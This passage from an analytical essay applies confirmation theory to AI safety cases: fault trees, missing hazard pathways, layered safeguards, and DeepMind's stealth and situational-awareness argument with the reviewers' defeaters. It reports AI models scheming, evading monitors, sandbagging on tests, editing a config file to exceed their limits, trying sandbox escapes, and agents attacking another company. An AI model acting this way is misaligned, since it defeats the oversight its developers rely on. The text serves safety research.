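Their proof covers a range of probabilities. In one case, "not A" and "not B" each fall from 54 to 50 percent while "neither" rises from 36 to 50 percent. The evidence in this case makes it certain that the pathways are both open or both closed, but the proof also covers evidence that leaves some chance that only one is open. Philosophers have proposed many formulas for measuring how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and Atkinson and colleagues check nine of them. The result holds for all nine, and for any other formula that is positive when the evidence raises the hypothesis's probability and negative when it lowers it.

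### Hempel's consequence condition

Hempel's *special consequence condition* requires that evidence for a claim also support whatever the claim entails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on confirmation, philosophers have often used it to justify predictions. Under this condition, evidence that all swans are white should also support the prediction that the next swan will be white. It would be just as natural to expect evidence that no pathway is open to support the claim that pathway A is not open.

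The condition holds if support means reaching a probability threshold, because a claim is never more probable than its consequences. It fails if support means raising probability. A consequence is usually true in more states than the claim itself, and evidence can lower the probability of those additional states by more than it raises the probability of the claim. "Neither open" is true in one state, and "not A" is also true in a second, "B only". When the auditor finds the shared safeguard, "neither open" gains 10 percentage points and "B only" loses almost 17. The probability of "not A" therefore falls from 65 to 58 percent, even though "neither open" entails it.

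Carnap argued, and Salmon agrees, that Hempel had confused two notions of confirmation. Some of Hempel's conditions are correct for high probability, but he proposed them for a notion he had described in terms of relevance. Hempel largely accepted Carnap's approach in 1964. Salmon was struck by how calmly he did so, and wondered whether Hempel had seen how much followed from giving up the condition. Carnap had made a similar mistake. In the preface to his second edition in 1962, he acknowledged that the first edition had mixed the two notions, as Karl Popper had pointed out.

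### Which sense a safety decision needs

A safety decision needs the threshold sense, because it depends on how probable the harm is now, not on how much the evidence changed that probability. The test result counts against pneumonia in Salmon's patient, but the patient still has a 91 percent chance of having it, so a doctor who withheld treatment because of the result would be making a serious mistake. The threshold sense also gives the company an answer for each pathway. If the chance that at least one pathway is open is at most 1 percent, the staff who screen requests and the staff who set permissions can each rely on that figure for their own pathway.

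Under the threshold sense, however, a claim can pass whatever the test finds, as in the example of the red team and the threshold of one half. A company that initially assumed its model was almost certainly safe could meet even a demanding threshold with almost no evidence. To judge such a claim, an outside reviewer would need to see the starting probability and the reasons for it, as well as the result.

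Salmon mentions a rule by Risto Hilpinen that requires both a high probability and an increase in probability. The rule is meant to avoid the lottery paradox, in which someone accepts, for each ticket, that it will lose and so has to accept that no ticket will win. But requiring an increase brings back the problem with consequences, even at high probabilities. Suppose that neither pathway is open in 900 of 1,000 deployments, only A is open in 45, only B in 45, and both in 10. An auditor makes some observation in 135 of the deployments where neither is open, in none where exactly one is open and in all 10 where both are. The observation raises the probability of "neither pathway is open" from 90 to 93.1 percent and lowers that of "pathway A is not open" from 94.5 to 93.1 percent. With a threshold of 90 percent, the first claim would meet the combined requirement and the second would not, even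 though the first entails the second.

Changes in probability are still useful for choosing and comparing tests. Salmon notes that calling one test of a hypothesis better than another can mean that its result would raise the hypothesis's probability by more. But such a comparison does not show how probable the hypotheses are. In an example from Atkinson and colleagues, a roulette wheel has the numbers 1 to 10, and the only clue is that the winning number is prime. One gambler guesses that it is 2, 3, 4, 5 or 9, and another guesses that it is 3, 5, 6, 7 or 8. The clue raises the probability of each guess from 50 to 75 percent. Both guesses are right if the number is 3 or 5, and the clue raises the probability of that from 20 to 50 percent. The clue therefore adds more to the probability that both guesses are right than to the probability of either one, but it is still less probable that both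 are right than that either one is.

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this confusion may explain why people sometimes judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts, although they leave the idea for psychologists to test. Someone writing a safety report could make the same mistake. They might correctly say that their evidence strengthens the case for "neither pathway is open" more than the case for "pathway A is not open", and then wrongly conclude that the first claim is more probable than the second, which is impossible because the first claim includes the second.

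## How do safety cases argue over several pathways?

A company that wants to show that its coding model will not cause serious damage will rarely have one piece of evidence that covers every way damage could happen. In its safety case, the company would usually split the claim into branches. It would cite red-team results to argue that pathway A is closed and the record of the model's permissions to argue the same for pathway B.

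Engineers often work out the branches with a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts with a harm (the top event) and traces it back to the conditions that could produce it. The conditions meet at gates. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the conditions below it holds, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them hold. A small fault tree for the coding model might look like this:

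```
Serious damage
└── OR
    ├── A: an outsider gets usable help with an attack
    │   └── AND
    │       ├── the model can write working attack code
    │       └── the filter lets the request through
    └── B: the model's own actions damage company systems
        └── AND
            ├── the model issues a destructive command
            ├── its permissions allow the command
            └── the monitor fails to stop the command
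```

The OR gate means the company has to rule out both branches, by De Morgan's law. The AND gates make this easier, because one missing condition rules out a branch. If the model has no write access, pathway B is ruled out even if the model often issues destructive commands and the monitor never notices them.

Extra evidence about one branch can't make up for a weakness in another, because the overall chance of damage is never lower than the chance of damage through any one branch.

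Developers can seldom rule out a pathway with certainty. Feakins and colleagues explain that safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard and, if they can't, try to reduce its probability or severity. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. British safety regulation uses the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a risk owner may stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A company could meet this standard for every pathway and still face a large total risk, because the standard applies to each remaining risk separately.

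### Is the list of pathways complete?

The argument for the top claim has three premises: if damage occurs, it occurs through A or through B; A is closed; and B is closed. Red-team results and permission records support only the last two. The first needs a *side-warrant*, the justification for a step in a safety case. Without that justification, the company has shown only that the model won't cause damage through the pathways the company considered.

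Let U be the claim that some pathway missing from the list is open. Damage requires an open pathway, so

P(damage) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(U).

Suppose there is at most a 0.4 percent chance that pathway A is open and at most a 0.5 percent chance that pathway B is. If the list is complete, the chance of damage is at most 0.9 percent. If there is also a 2 percent chance that an unlisted pathway is open, the limit rises to 2.9 percent, and further testing for A and B cannot bring it below 2 percent.

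METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, identified a gap of this kind in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. One section assessed the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. Evidence that a model can't do all the research by itself doesn't rule out this pathway.

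A list can also be incomplete because a company has divided the work between several safety cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an examination of one Google DeepMind safety case by six reviewers. DeepMind's safety framework has separate risk categories for misuse, machine-learning research, and misalignment (when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). The reviewers point out that misuse and misalignment could combine to cause a harm. They add that the framework doesn't cover risks from mistakes or from the interaction of many AI systems, both of which DeepMind has described elsewhere. A company could write a sound safety case for each category and still miss these harms.

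A company can easily guarantee a complete list by dividing the possibilities exhaustively, for example into damage that involves a malicious outsider and damage that doesn't. But the second category includes many pathways besides a carelessly deleted database, and the company would still need to show that it had found every pathway in it.

*Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas described in a 2018 handbook, is a more systematic way to look for pathways. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the *control structure*, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. For each control action, the analyst asks whether it could be hazardous to take the action, fail to take it, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it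 too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst looks for scenarios that could lead to these unsafe actions.

Suppose the coding model proposes changes to a database and the company's staff approve them. If someone approves a deletion before a backup has finished, the company could lose data even though the model, the approver and the backup program all followed their instructions. A fault tree that lists only broken components would miss this pathway, because no component has broken. An analyst using STPA can find it by asking when an approval would come too early, but is unlikely to find pathways that involve a tool left out of the control structure.

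The DeepMind reviewers recommend that developers give reviewers a model, such as a control structure, of the environment where the system will operate. DeepMind's safety case was for "internal deployment", but it did not fully specify which teams would use the system, for what purposes or under what oversight. The reviewers could not tell whether internal deployment included all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products such as Android and Search. They also recommend that reviewers make their own list of pathways and compare it with the developer's. A difference between the lists may reveal an omission, but agreement is weaker evidence of completeness because both groups may have overlooked the same pathway.

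### Is the evidence about the right claim?

A company could have a complete list and plenty of test results but still lack evidence for the claims it needs. A red team's failure to get attack code directly supports only the claim that these testers did not get it with their methods in the time they had. To conclude that pathway A is closed, the company needs reasons to think that real attackers would not do better. Feakins and colleagues criticise an earlier safety case template for placing evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no such argument to connect them.

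Sometimes the evidence is about a different system from the one in the safety case. The DeepMind reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. For the coding model, a test without tools would provide little evidence about pathway B.

Evidence can also go out of date. The reviewers report that DeepMind sets alert thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model stays below a threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the corresponding danger level either. But the reviewers note that developers are working to improve some abilities that could undermine the safety case, because those abilities also make products more useful, and they want the safety case to specify what behaviour would make it invalid. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report limits its claims to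 Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so its conclusions do not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

### Do the pathways affect one another?

If the list of hazard pathways is complete and every pathway on it is closed, the model won't cause damage, so the argument doesn't need a separate premise that the pathways don't interact. Interaction still matters because different teams usually gather the evidence for different pathways, and each team makes assumptions about the rest of the system. For example, a team might conclude that one pathway is closed because a monitor stops destructive commands. That conclusion no longer follows if something on another pathway disables the monitor.

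The DeepMind reviewers divide pathways into two classes. On a *precursor pathway*, a model already in use weakens the developer's safety infrastructure, and a later model exploits the weakness. A misaligned model might do this deliberately, but the infrastructure may also decay because staff rely too much on AI. On a *harm-materialisation pathway*, a model directly causes severe harm, either because it acts on misaligned aims or because human error has created unsafe operating conditions. A precursor pathway can come before any harm-materialisation pathway, and it makes the harm more likely and more severe by weakening the defences that would otherwise have stopped it.

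Invented figures for the coding model show how large the effect can be. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the model issues a destructive command during the next year, and the monitor misses such commands 5 percent of the time. The chance of damage is then 1 percent. But suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that staff come to trust the model so much that they stop maintaining the monitor, which would then miss 60 percent of such commands. If this neglect doesn't affect how often the model issues them, the overall chance of a miss is

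0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%,

and the chance of damage is 2.1 percent. The neglect more than doubles the risk, yet a list of the ways the model can damage company systems would probably leave it out, because neglecting a monitor does no damage by itself.

The sum of the pathways' probabilities is still a valid upper limit on the set's probability, but each probability must already allow for precursors. In this example, a company that used the 1 percent figure would understate the limit. If the same monitor also helped stop attacks by outsiders, the company would have to revise its figure for A as well.

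A measure against one hazard can also worsen another. Feakins and colleagues give an example involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model may learn dangerous information about these weapons from its training data, and developers cannot remove all of it, so they might train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. But this training can make a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. A risk owner may decide that the trade-off is worthwhile, but would need to see both branches first.

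### What current safety cases do

The case study by Feakins and colleagues has the standard branching structure. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The next level covers two hazardous events, CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment (in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not). For each event, they divide the argument into controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, and support each part with its own evidence from published research. This division reflects their view that developers should make a system safe through decisions at every stage, not just test it at the end.

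Feakins and colleagues draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard notation for diagrams that link claims to the arguments and evidence for them. They say the two events are only examples of many that could be hazardous. The case study therefore shows how to organise evidence, but it couldn't establish its top claim even if both branches were sound. It also gives no overall probability of catastrophe.

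Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk apply a similar approach to real models. The first concerned misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) described it as an early pilot, and Anthropic's safety policy did not yet depend on the result. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also meant the assessment to apply to future models within a stated scope. METR saw drafts with and without the passages that Anthropic removed for publication, and agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

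The pathways in Anthropic's sabotage reports include interfering with research at other AI developers and with decisions in major governments. *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Has a Structural Blind Spot*, a LessWrong forum post, counts nine pathways and three general claims in the pilot report. The post appeared in February 2026, a day after the first version of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, so the count may refer to that report instead.

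A general claim can support several branches of a safety case. For example, if a developer could show that a model has no lasting aims of its own, this would rule out every pathway that requires such aims, without a separate proof for each. But the branches would then depend on the same evidence, so an error in it would weaken all of them. A reviewer who counted them as nine separate arguments might overestimate how robust the safety case is.

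Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the total risk as "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic had said in an earlier set of safety case sketches that a safety case should ideally end with a limit on the probability of catastrophe. A total given in words is hard to check against the risks that make it up. If "very low" meant below 1 percent, for example, nine very low risks could add up to almost 9 percent.

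In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of the February and March versions of the report on Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in some places.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for safety cases are organised mainly by safeguard. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its behaviour. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the three main safeguards are training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. The proposed evidence includes attempts to break out of the *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running the model, and records of whether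 models recognise that they are being tested. The guidelines don't cover deployment inside or outside the company. They describe what a safety case should contain and don't assess a particular model, so they don't report a total risk.

Organising a safety case by safeguard helps when the list of pathways is incomplete, because a sandbox may block routes that nobody thought of. But it can hide a pathway that no safeguard blocks. A sandbox might stop the coding model from deleting a database, but it wouldn't stop the model from giving an outsider attack code in an ordinary answer. The company would still need to check each known pathway against the list of safeguards. OpenAI's guidelines include an item called "Residual risk completeness", which suggests that OpenAI sees the need for some check on the risks that remain after the safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently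 Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but still has a "worry about the enumeration pattern". He also doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

In November 2026, OpenAI described four layers of protection and said it evaluates whether they are sufficient together at each stage, from training to public release. It relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls as models gain wider access. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

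Layers form an AND gate, since harm occurs only if all the relevant ones fail. Suppose three layers each fail 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail at once 0.1 percent of the time. But if the same cause always disables all three, they fail at once 10 percent of the time, and the second and third layers add no protection. Evidence about each layer separately can't distinguish these cases. To justify the 0.1 percent figure, a developer would need evidence about how the layers fail together, including whether a precursor pathway could weaken several of them.

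### Evidence about the whole system

Some evidence concerns the system as a whole. If the coding model has worked for a year without causing damage, it has not caused damage through A, B or any pathway missing from the list. A test designed for one known pathway would not cover the missing ones. But a pathway may be open without having led to harm, so the record does not show that every pathway is closed. How strongly it counts against future harm depends on how much use it covers and how closely that use resembles future use.

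Feakins and colleagues warn against relying on such a record alone. They compare AI models with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". If no outsider asked the coding model for attack code during its year of use, the absence of damage provides almost no evidence about pathway A, and a week of red-teaming could provide more.

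OpenAI has also invited outsiders to examine claims that cover many pathways at once. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, Apollo Research will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Demanding evaluations and red-teaming do not lead them to do so.
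- They have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The third claim is that no incidents have occurred, and the evidence for it depends partly on the fourth. If OpenAI couldn't detect an attempt, its record would be clean whether or not a model had made one. A precursor pathway could also be well advanced during a year without incidents, since a weakened monitor causes no damage until the model issues a command that the monitor should have stopped.

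## What follows if a safety case shows only that at least one condition for safety holds?

A *disjunctive safety claim* states that at least one of several conditions for safety holds, without stating which. The safety case that the six reviewers examined, from Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025), relies on such a claim. It concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model needs two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them.

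One ability is *stealth*, which means getting round the developer's oversight. The other is *situational awareness*, which means working out and using relevant details of the model's setting. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) restates the requirement as basic situational awareness and "top human-level" stealth. It applies the requirement to three threats: sabotage of code, research and people's decisions.

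### Why the argument is valid

The argument has two premises:

- *Need-both premise:* a model can cause severe harm by scheming only if it has both stealth and situational awareness.
- *Lacks-one premise:* this model lacks stealth or lacks situational awareness.

A model that lacks at least one of the two abilities does not have both. So if causing severe harm by scheming requires both, the model can't do it. This argument is also valid in intuitionistic logic, because the step from "lacks one or lacks the other" to "does not have both" uses the half of De Morgan's law that holds there.

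If a developer has established that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, the safety case only needs to show that the model lacks at least one of them. Suppose testers give the model a full sabotage exercise that requires both abilities and nothing else the model might lack. If the model tries its best and fails, the failure shows that it lacks at least one of the abilities without showing which. This is non-prime evidence. But if either ability were enough for severe harm, each would be a separate hazard pathway, and the failed exercise would rule out neither.

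### What the tests found

DeepMind tested the two abilities separately, with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In a stealth test called Strategic Rule Breaking, the model works as a customer support agent and can close more tickets by breaking the rules. A separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so the model has to work out when it can cheat. In Max Tokens, a situational awareness test, a configuration file limits the length of the model's output. The task requires a longer answer, so the model has to find the limit and edit the file to complete it.

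DeepMind compared the model's performance on stealth tasks with that of people and set a pass rate for situational awareness. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and advised taking the human baselines "with a pinch of salt". Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the most demanding covert tasks and failed most of the situational awareness tests. The results of a stealth test about influencing people were less reassuring. Current models swayed human decisions without detection 35 to 56 percent of the time.

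In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, though the report elsewhere counts five stealth challenges. The testers used a slightly earlier version of the model and gave it 50 attempts at each challenge. Its scores were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, but it did better on two situational awareness challenges and much worse on one stealth challenge.

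DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro did not yet have the necessary skills "on both the stealth and situational awareness challenges". This could mean that the model fails at least one of the two requirements or that it fails both. The low scores on both sets of tests suggest that it fails both, but the argument requires only that it fail at least one.

Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances. DeepMind judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehaviour in about 2 to 3 percent of simulated scenarios, and more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. These findings do not affect either premise, since the safety case already assumes that the model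 might be misaligned. But the more inclined a model is to scheme, the more its safety depends on its being unable to succeed.

DeepMind has to establish the lacks-one premise again as its models improve, because one model's scores can't show what a more capable model lacks. The original safety case covered only Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors within four months, and that period had passed by the time of the Gemini 3 Pro report. Google soon released another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) describes as Google's most advanced for complex tasks.

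The premise that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to threaten human control is now part of DeepMind's formal policy. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and attached no explicit criteria for accepting risk. The April 2026 version has a "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level, which a model reaches only if it has enough of both abilities to threaten human control. DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of the framework's levels as posing an acceptable risk. If a model reaches this one, DeepMind will periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from internal use, and add safeguards if necessary. The framework defines stealth as the ability to get round "basic oversight mechanisms", which seems a lower bar than the top human-level stealth required in the original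 argument, so a model could reach the level before it met that requirement.

### How the reviewers tested the argument

The review team used a method called Assurance 2.0, which requires confidence strong enough that no credible doubt could overturn it. A *defeater* is a stated reason to doubt a step or a piece of evidence in a safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends searching for defeaters systematically and recording the results in the safety case. If a defeater is correct, the developer has to change the argument or the AI system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case as incomplete until each defeater is either dismissed or accepted as a residual doubt.

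Each of the six reviewers spent about one day a week on the work for three months. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluations, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft of their paper. The reviewers first read the safety case separately, to avoid influencing one another. Two of them then each checked the logic of one branch and criticised the other's findings. The team also modelled the deployed system as eleven components. DeepMind's tests had examined only one of these, the language model.

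The reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the authors' natural bias towards their own case. They judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as exploratory research. Some of their criticisms would matter less if it was research.

Two of the reviewers' defeaters are objections to the premise that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. The first is that a model with stealth but no situational awareness could still cause severe harm, because someone might supply the relevant information in its prompt. The second is that a model with situational awareness but no stealth could persuade employees to reduce oversight, or cause harm openly with people's support. For both, the reviewers recommend that DeepMind "convert the disjunctive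 argument to a conjunctive argument". DeepMind would then have to show that the model has neither stealth nor situational awareness.

DeepMind could answer part of each defeater. If a model can use information in its prompt to plan sabotage, it arguably has some situational awareness by DeepMind's definition, and the problem is that the tests didn't supply such information. A model that causes harm openly is not scheming. But DeepMind's headline claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", doesn't mention scheming, so the defeaters damage it more than they damage the narrower claim about scheming.

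The reviewers also looked for real cases of severe harm without exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Losses from the CrowdStrike update exceeded the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half that amount. These were accidents, so they don't show that anyone could do the same deliberately and escape detection. But they undermine DeepMind's supporting claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which DeepMind inferred that a model would need top human-level stealth.

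A separate objection comes from guidance on Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), the notation that the reviewers used. The guidance discourages disjunctive arguments because "in many cases both subclaims are needed to provide adequate confidence". This objection concerns the strength of the evidence, and it could hold even if severe harm requires both abilities.

The reviewers use "or" themselves in their *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails. In one counter-case, they give six objections to the evaluations and treat any sufficiently strong one as enough. This is consistent, because an argument that depends on several premises fails if any of them fails. A critic can therefore succeed with one objection, while the developer has to answer all six.

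### How strong is the evidence for each ability's absence?

The reviewers graded the evidence by asking whether each result was more likely if a claim was true than if it was false. They used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, and gave no numerical estimates because the necessary probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
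|---|---|---|
| The tests are a good guide to the ability | moderate | weak |
| The model does poorly on the tests | moderate | moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | weak | weak |

The most useful results on stealth came from a test of covering up traces and a test of evading a monitor. The reviewers gave less weight to Strategic Rule Breaking, because a model might do badly on it for reasons other than a lack of stealth. They are less clear about the remaining two tests, which they call weak evidence about stealth in one appendix and count as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in another.

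Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests required the model to realise that it could complete a task only by changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Nearly all of the eleven took place in a single session, so they could miss awareness that a system with a memory builds up over time.

These grades measure support in the relevance sense, meaning how well the evidence separates a claim from its denial. They don't give the probability that the model lacks a particular ability, so they can't be used to calculate the probability that it lacks at least one of the two. The two reviewers who assigned the grades found the exercise valuable for examining the evidence closely, but said that its outputs were "not directly useful".

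### Does harm need both abilities, or is either enough?

The two defeaters turn the AND gate above the abilities into an OR gate. Suppose a model has each ability independently with probability 0.2.

| The model has | Probability | Severe harm possible if it needs both? | Severe harm possible if either is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.64 | no | no |
| Stealth only | 0.16 | no | yes |
| Situational awareness only | 0.16 | no | yes |
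| Both | 0.04 | yes | yes |
| **Probability that severe harm is possible** | | **0.04** | **0.36** |

The probability is nine times as high if either ability is enough for scheming as it is if both are needed, although the evidence about the model is the same. More testing of the model wouldn't settle which figure applies, because the disagreement is about which abilities scheming requires.

Even a modest doubt about the need-both premise can therefore outweigh a lot of evidence about the model. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that severe harm needs both abilities and a 10 percent chance that either is enough. The overall probability is

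0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.072.

Half of this comes from the 10 percent chance that the premise is wrong. A developer in this position might gain more from examining how harm could occur than from running another set of tests.

The difference shrinks if the two abilities tend to occur together. If a model always has both or neither, the probability is 0.2 whether harm needs one ability or two. Some positive dependence seems likely, because the reviewers note that stealth draws on planning and structured thinking, and these probably also help a model work out its situation.

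A conjunctive argument would answer both defeaters, but it would need stronger evidence. In the example, the model lacks at least one ability with probability 0.96 but lacks both with probability only 0.64. To raise the probability that it lacks both to 0.96, assuming independence, the developer would need about 0.98 for each absence. That means reducing the doubt about each absence from 20 percent to about 2 percent.

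The conversion also wouldn't be enough to support DeepMind's broad claim. The reviewers describe an engineer who gives a coding assistant too much access to a system that serves customers. The assistant changes the system's configuration, a colleague approves the change, and the system fails under ordinary demand. The assistant needs to be able to write code, but it doesn't need stealth or situational awareness, so showing that a model lacks both of those abilities wouldn't rule out this pathway. DeepMind would have to restrict its claim to scheming or add arguments about the other pathways.

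### Two supports and a shared fault

If the need-both premise is true, DeepMind has two possible ways to support the same conclusion, and either would be enough. Safety engineers call this a *multi-legged argument*. One leg might use statistical testing, and the other a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) mentions the safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which used two legs to argue that the software in the station's protection system was reliable.

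Bloomfield and Littlewood call two legs of an argument independent if their doubts multiply, so two legs that each give 90 percent confidence in a claim together give 99 percent. They think such independence is unlikely in practice and work out what happens when the legs share weaknesses. In one example, each leg has a 10 percent chance of resting on a false assumption, and even if the assumption is true, the leg leaves a 10 percent doubt about the claim. If we pessimistically treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is false, a single leg gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent confidence.

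Let r be the probability that both assumptions are false. If we also assume, pessimistically, that two sound legs give no more confidence than one, confidence in the claim is 0.9 × (1 − r).

| Probability that both assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as if independent) | 89.1% |
| 0% (they never fail together) | 90% |

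A second argument leg nearly removes the doubt about assumptions if the two legs' assumptions fail independently, but it adds nothing if they always fail together. Confidence would rise to 97.2 percent if the assumptions were independent and two sound legs made the claim certain, but Bloomfield and Littlewood call this perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

Bloomfield and Littlewood expect the legs of an argument to be dependent because one false assumption suggests that the people making the argument don't understand the system well. If the tests turned out not to resemble real use, you might also start to doubt the specification used in the proof. A developer could try to choose legs with opposite weaknesses, but Bloomfield and Littlewood expect this to require weaker assumptions and therefore more evidence.

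The same reasoning applies to DeepMind's argument. If there is an 80 percent chance that the model lacks stealth and an 80 percent chance that it lacks situational awareness, the chance that it lacks at least one is 96 percent if the two are independent. If the model must either have both or lack both, the chance is 80 percent, no higher than for either one alone.

One fault could undermine both sets of tests. In *sandbagging*, a model deliberately does badly because it recognises that it is being tested. The reviewers list this doubt against the stealth results and again against the situational awareness results. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the model has both abilities and hides them in both sets of tests. To keep each support at 80 percent overall, each absence must have a probability of 8/9 when the model isn't sandbagging. If the absences are independent in that case, the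 chance that the model lacks at least one ability is

0.9 × (1 − 1/9 × 1/9) ≈ 0.889.

The shared fault removes almost half of the 16 points that the second support would otherwise add. It also sets a limit of 90 percent, no matter how much more testing the developer does with methods that sandbagging could defeat.

Google DeepMind checked for sandbagging in its tests of Gemini 3 Pro and found no examples, but it did find transcripts in which the model showed clear awareness of being in an artificial environment. The checks reduce the shared doubt, but a model skilled at concealment might also pass them.

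### Can a second support make things worse?

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, analyse an argument with two legs, one based on testing and the other on proof. They represent a safety assessor's beliefs as a network of probabilities connecting the system's reliability, the correctness of its specification and the correctness of the *oracle*, which decides whether the system has passed each test. In one plausible example, adding the second leg cuts doubt about the claim by two thirds. But they also find cases in which a second leg that entirely supports the claim lowers confidence in it.

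In *Hugin Intro*, Rushby gives an example of how this kind of paradox can arise. More success in testing can raise doubts about the oracle, because if a system passes every test, the oracle may be passing everything. He reports that the paradoxes disappear if one leg, when sound, establishes that the system is perfect. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether such reversals occur when real experts judge real systems.

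Sandbagging could produce a similar reversal in a disjunctive safety case. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 400 lack only stealth, 400 lack only situational awareness, 100 lack both, and 100 have both. The tests are accurate unless a model sandbags. Of the 100 models with both abilities, 20 sandbag on every test.

| Claim | Before testing | After failing the stealth tests | After failing both sets |
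|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks stealth | 50% | 96.2% | 83.3% |
| Lacks situational awareness | 50% | 19.2% | 83.3% |
| **Lacks at least one** | **90%** | **96.2%** | **83.3%** |

Failing the stealth tests is good news because it raises the probability that the model lacks at least one of the two abilities. But if the model also fails the situational awareness tests, that probability falls below what it was before either set of tests. Most models that lack stealth would have passed the situational awareness tests, so failing both sets makes sandbagging a more likely explanation. Carnap described this kind of reversal, in which the two failures together make each absence more probable but make it less probable that at least one ability is absent.

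The size of the effect depends heavily on the starting figures. If 700 of the models lacked both abilities, while only 100 lacked just the first and 100 just the second, failing the second set of tests would lower the probability only from 97.6 to 97.2 percent. The early Gemini models may have been closer to this case. As models gain abilities, fewer will lack both, and a model that fails all the tests will deserve more suspicion.

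### When is a disjunctive claim enough?

If severe harm requires both situational awareness and stealth, a developer who insists on proving that both are absent may reject a safe model. The claim that at least one is absent is always at least as probable as the claim that both are, and it can still be true if the developer is wrong about either ability. It can also remain true after some progress in AI, because a model that gained situational awareness would still be unable to scheme successfully if it lacked stealth.

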